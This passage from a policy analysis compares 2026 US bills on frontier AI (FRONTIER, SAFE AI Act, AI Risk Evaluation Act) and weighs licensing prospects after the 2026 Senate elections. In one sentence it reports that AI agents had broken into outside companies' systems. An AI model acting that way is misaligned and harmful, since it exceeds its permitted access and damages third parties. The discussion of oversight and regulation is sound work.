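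Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to verify models. Unlike the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the July version divided developers into three groups, which is one answer to the complaint that regulation protects big companies. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would have had to publish information and report incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have had to publish a safety plan, register and undergo a yearly outside audit. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican,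 defending this approach by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way."

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed too dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect outsiders. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

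The SAFE AI Act would fix two weaknesses in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which lacks a safety standard and has limited reach over internal use. But most of the new rules would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay when companies release new models every few months. The commerce secretary's emergency power to stop a model would take effect almost immediately. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes this power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

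A power to block models has one important weakness compared with licensing, which is that a developer can release a model unless officials act in time. Licensing makes the developer wait for approval, so a slow regulator holds up harmless models, but under a blocking power the same delay lets dangerous models through. The SAFE AI Act would reduce that danger by requiring tests and standards before release, so it is closer to licensing than its emergency power alone would suggest.

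These proposals show that a member of Congress could seriously propose licensing under Trump, but not that Hawley and Blumenthal could have passed it in 2025. The sponsors of the new bills wrote them after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems and AI researchers had publicly warned of extinction. Hawley and Blumenthal had neither event to point to in 2025. The MONITOR Act also has no Republican sponsor, and the SAFE AI Act has only one.

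Even a bill with more support can stall. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17. At most, the rival bills show that the senators could have kept a licensing bill ready. If they had spent 2025 working out a standard and a threshold, they would have had a text to offer when the break-ins led other members to look for one.

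### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats won control of the Senate on November 3, 2026. They made at least the net gain of four seats they needed for a 51 to 49 majority, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Two weeks later, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates for Democratic leader that the party could hold as many as 56 seats. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to also take over the House in January.

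Republicans run the Senate until January, when Democrats will begin choosing the committee chairs. Hawley will then lose his subcommittee chairmanship, and Blumenthal could lead a subcommittee again. Maria Cantwell, who has called for independent testing of AI models, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. That would remove the most obvious obstacle to the AI Risk Evaluation Act, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and it would compete with the newer bills.

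Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans if it had 56 seats and nine if it had 51. Hawley would be an obvious Republican to ask. Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in the House and, if all 100 senators voted, 67 votes in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans even if Democrats had 56 seats. Democrats could therefore bring a licensing bill to the floor in 2027, but they could hardly enact one without Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

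Voters gave the senators some reason to pursue their AI bills. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of voters in exit polls called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two issues, so some of those voters may have been angry about their electricity bills and had no opinion on licensing.

Democrats have not agreed on a plan. In *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, Gioino (2026) reports that Hickenlooper said frontier models need regulation like that for nuclear weapons and airplanes. Brad Smith used the airplane comparison for licensing in 2023. But Hickenlooper did not mention licensing in his letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). He asked for outside evaluations, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He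 also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors on their own.

Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI too, and the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly. Such a committee could help with a bill like the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which involves the Energy Department but was referred to the Commerce Committee, while its sponsors sit on the Judiciary Committee. But Hickenlooper wants the select committee to complement the existing ones, so their chairs would probably still decide which AI bills get a markup.
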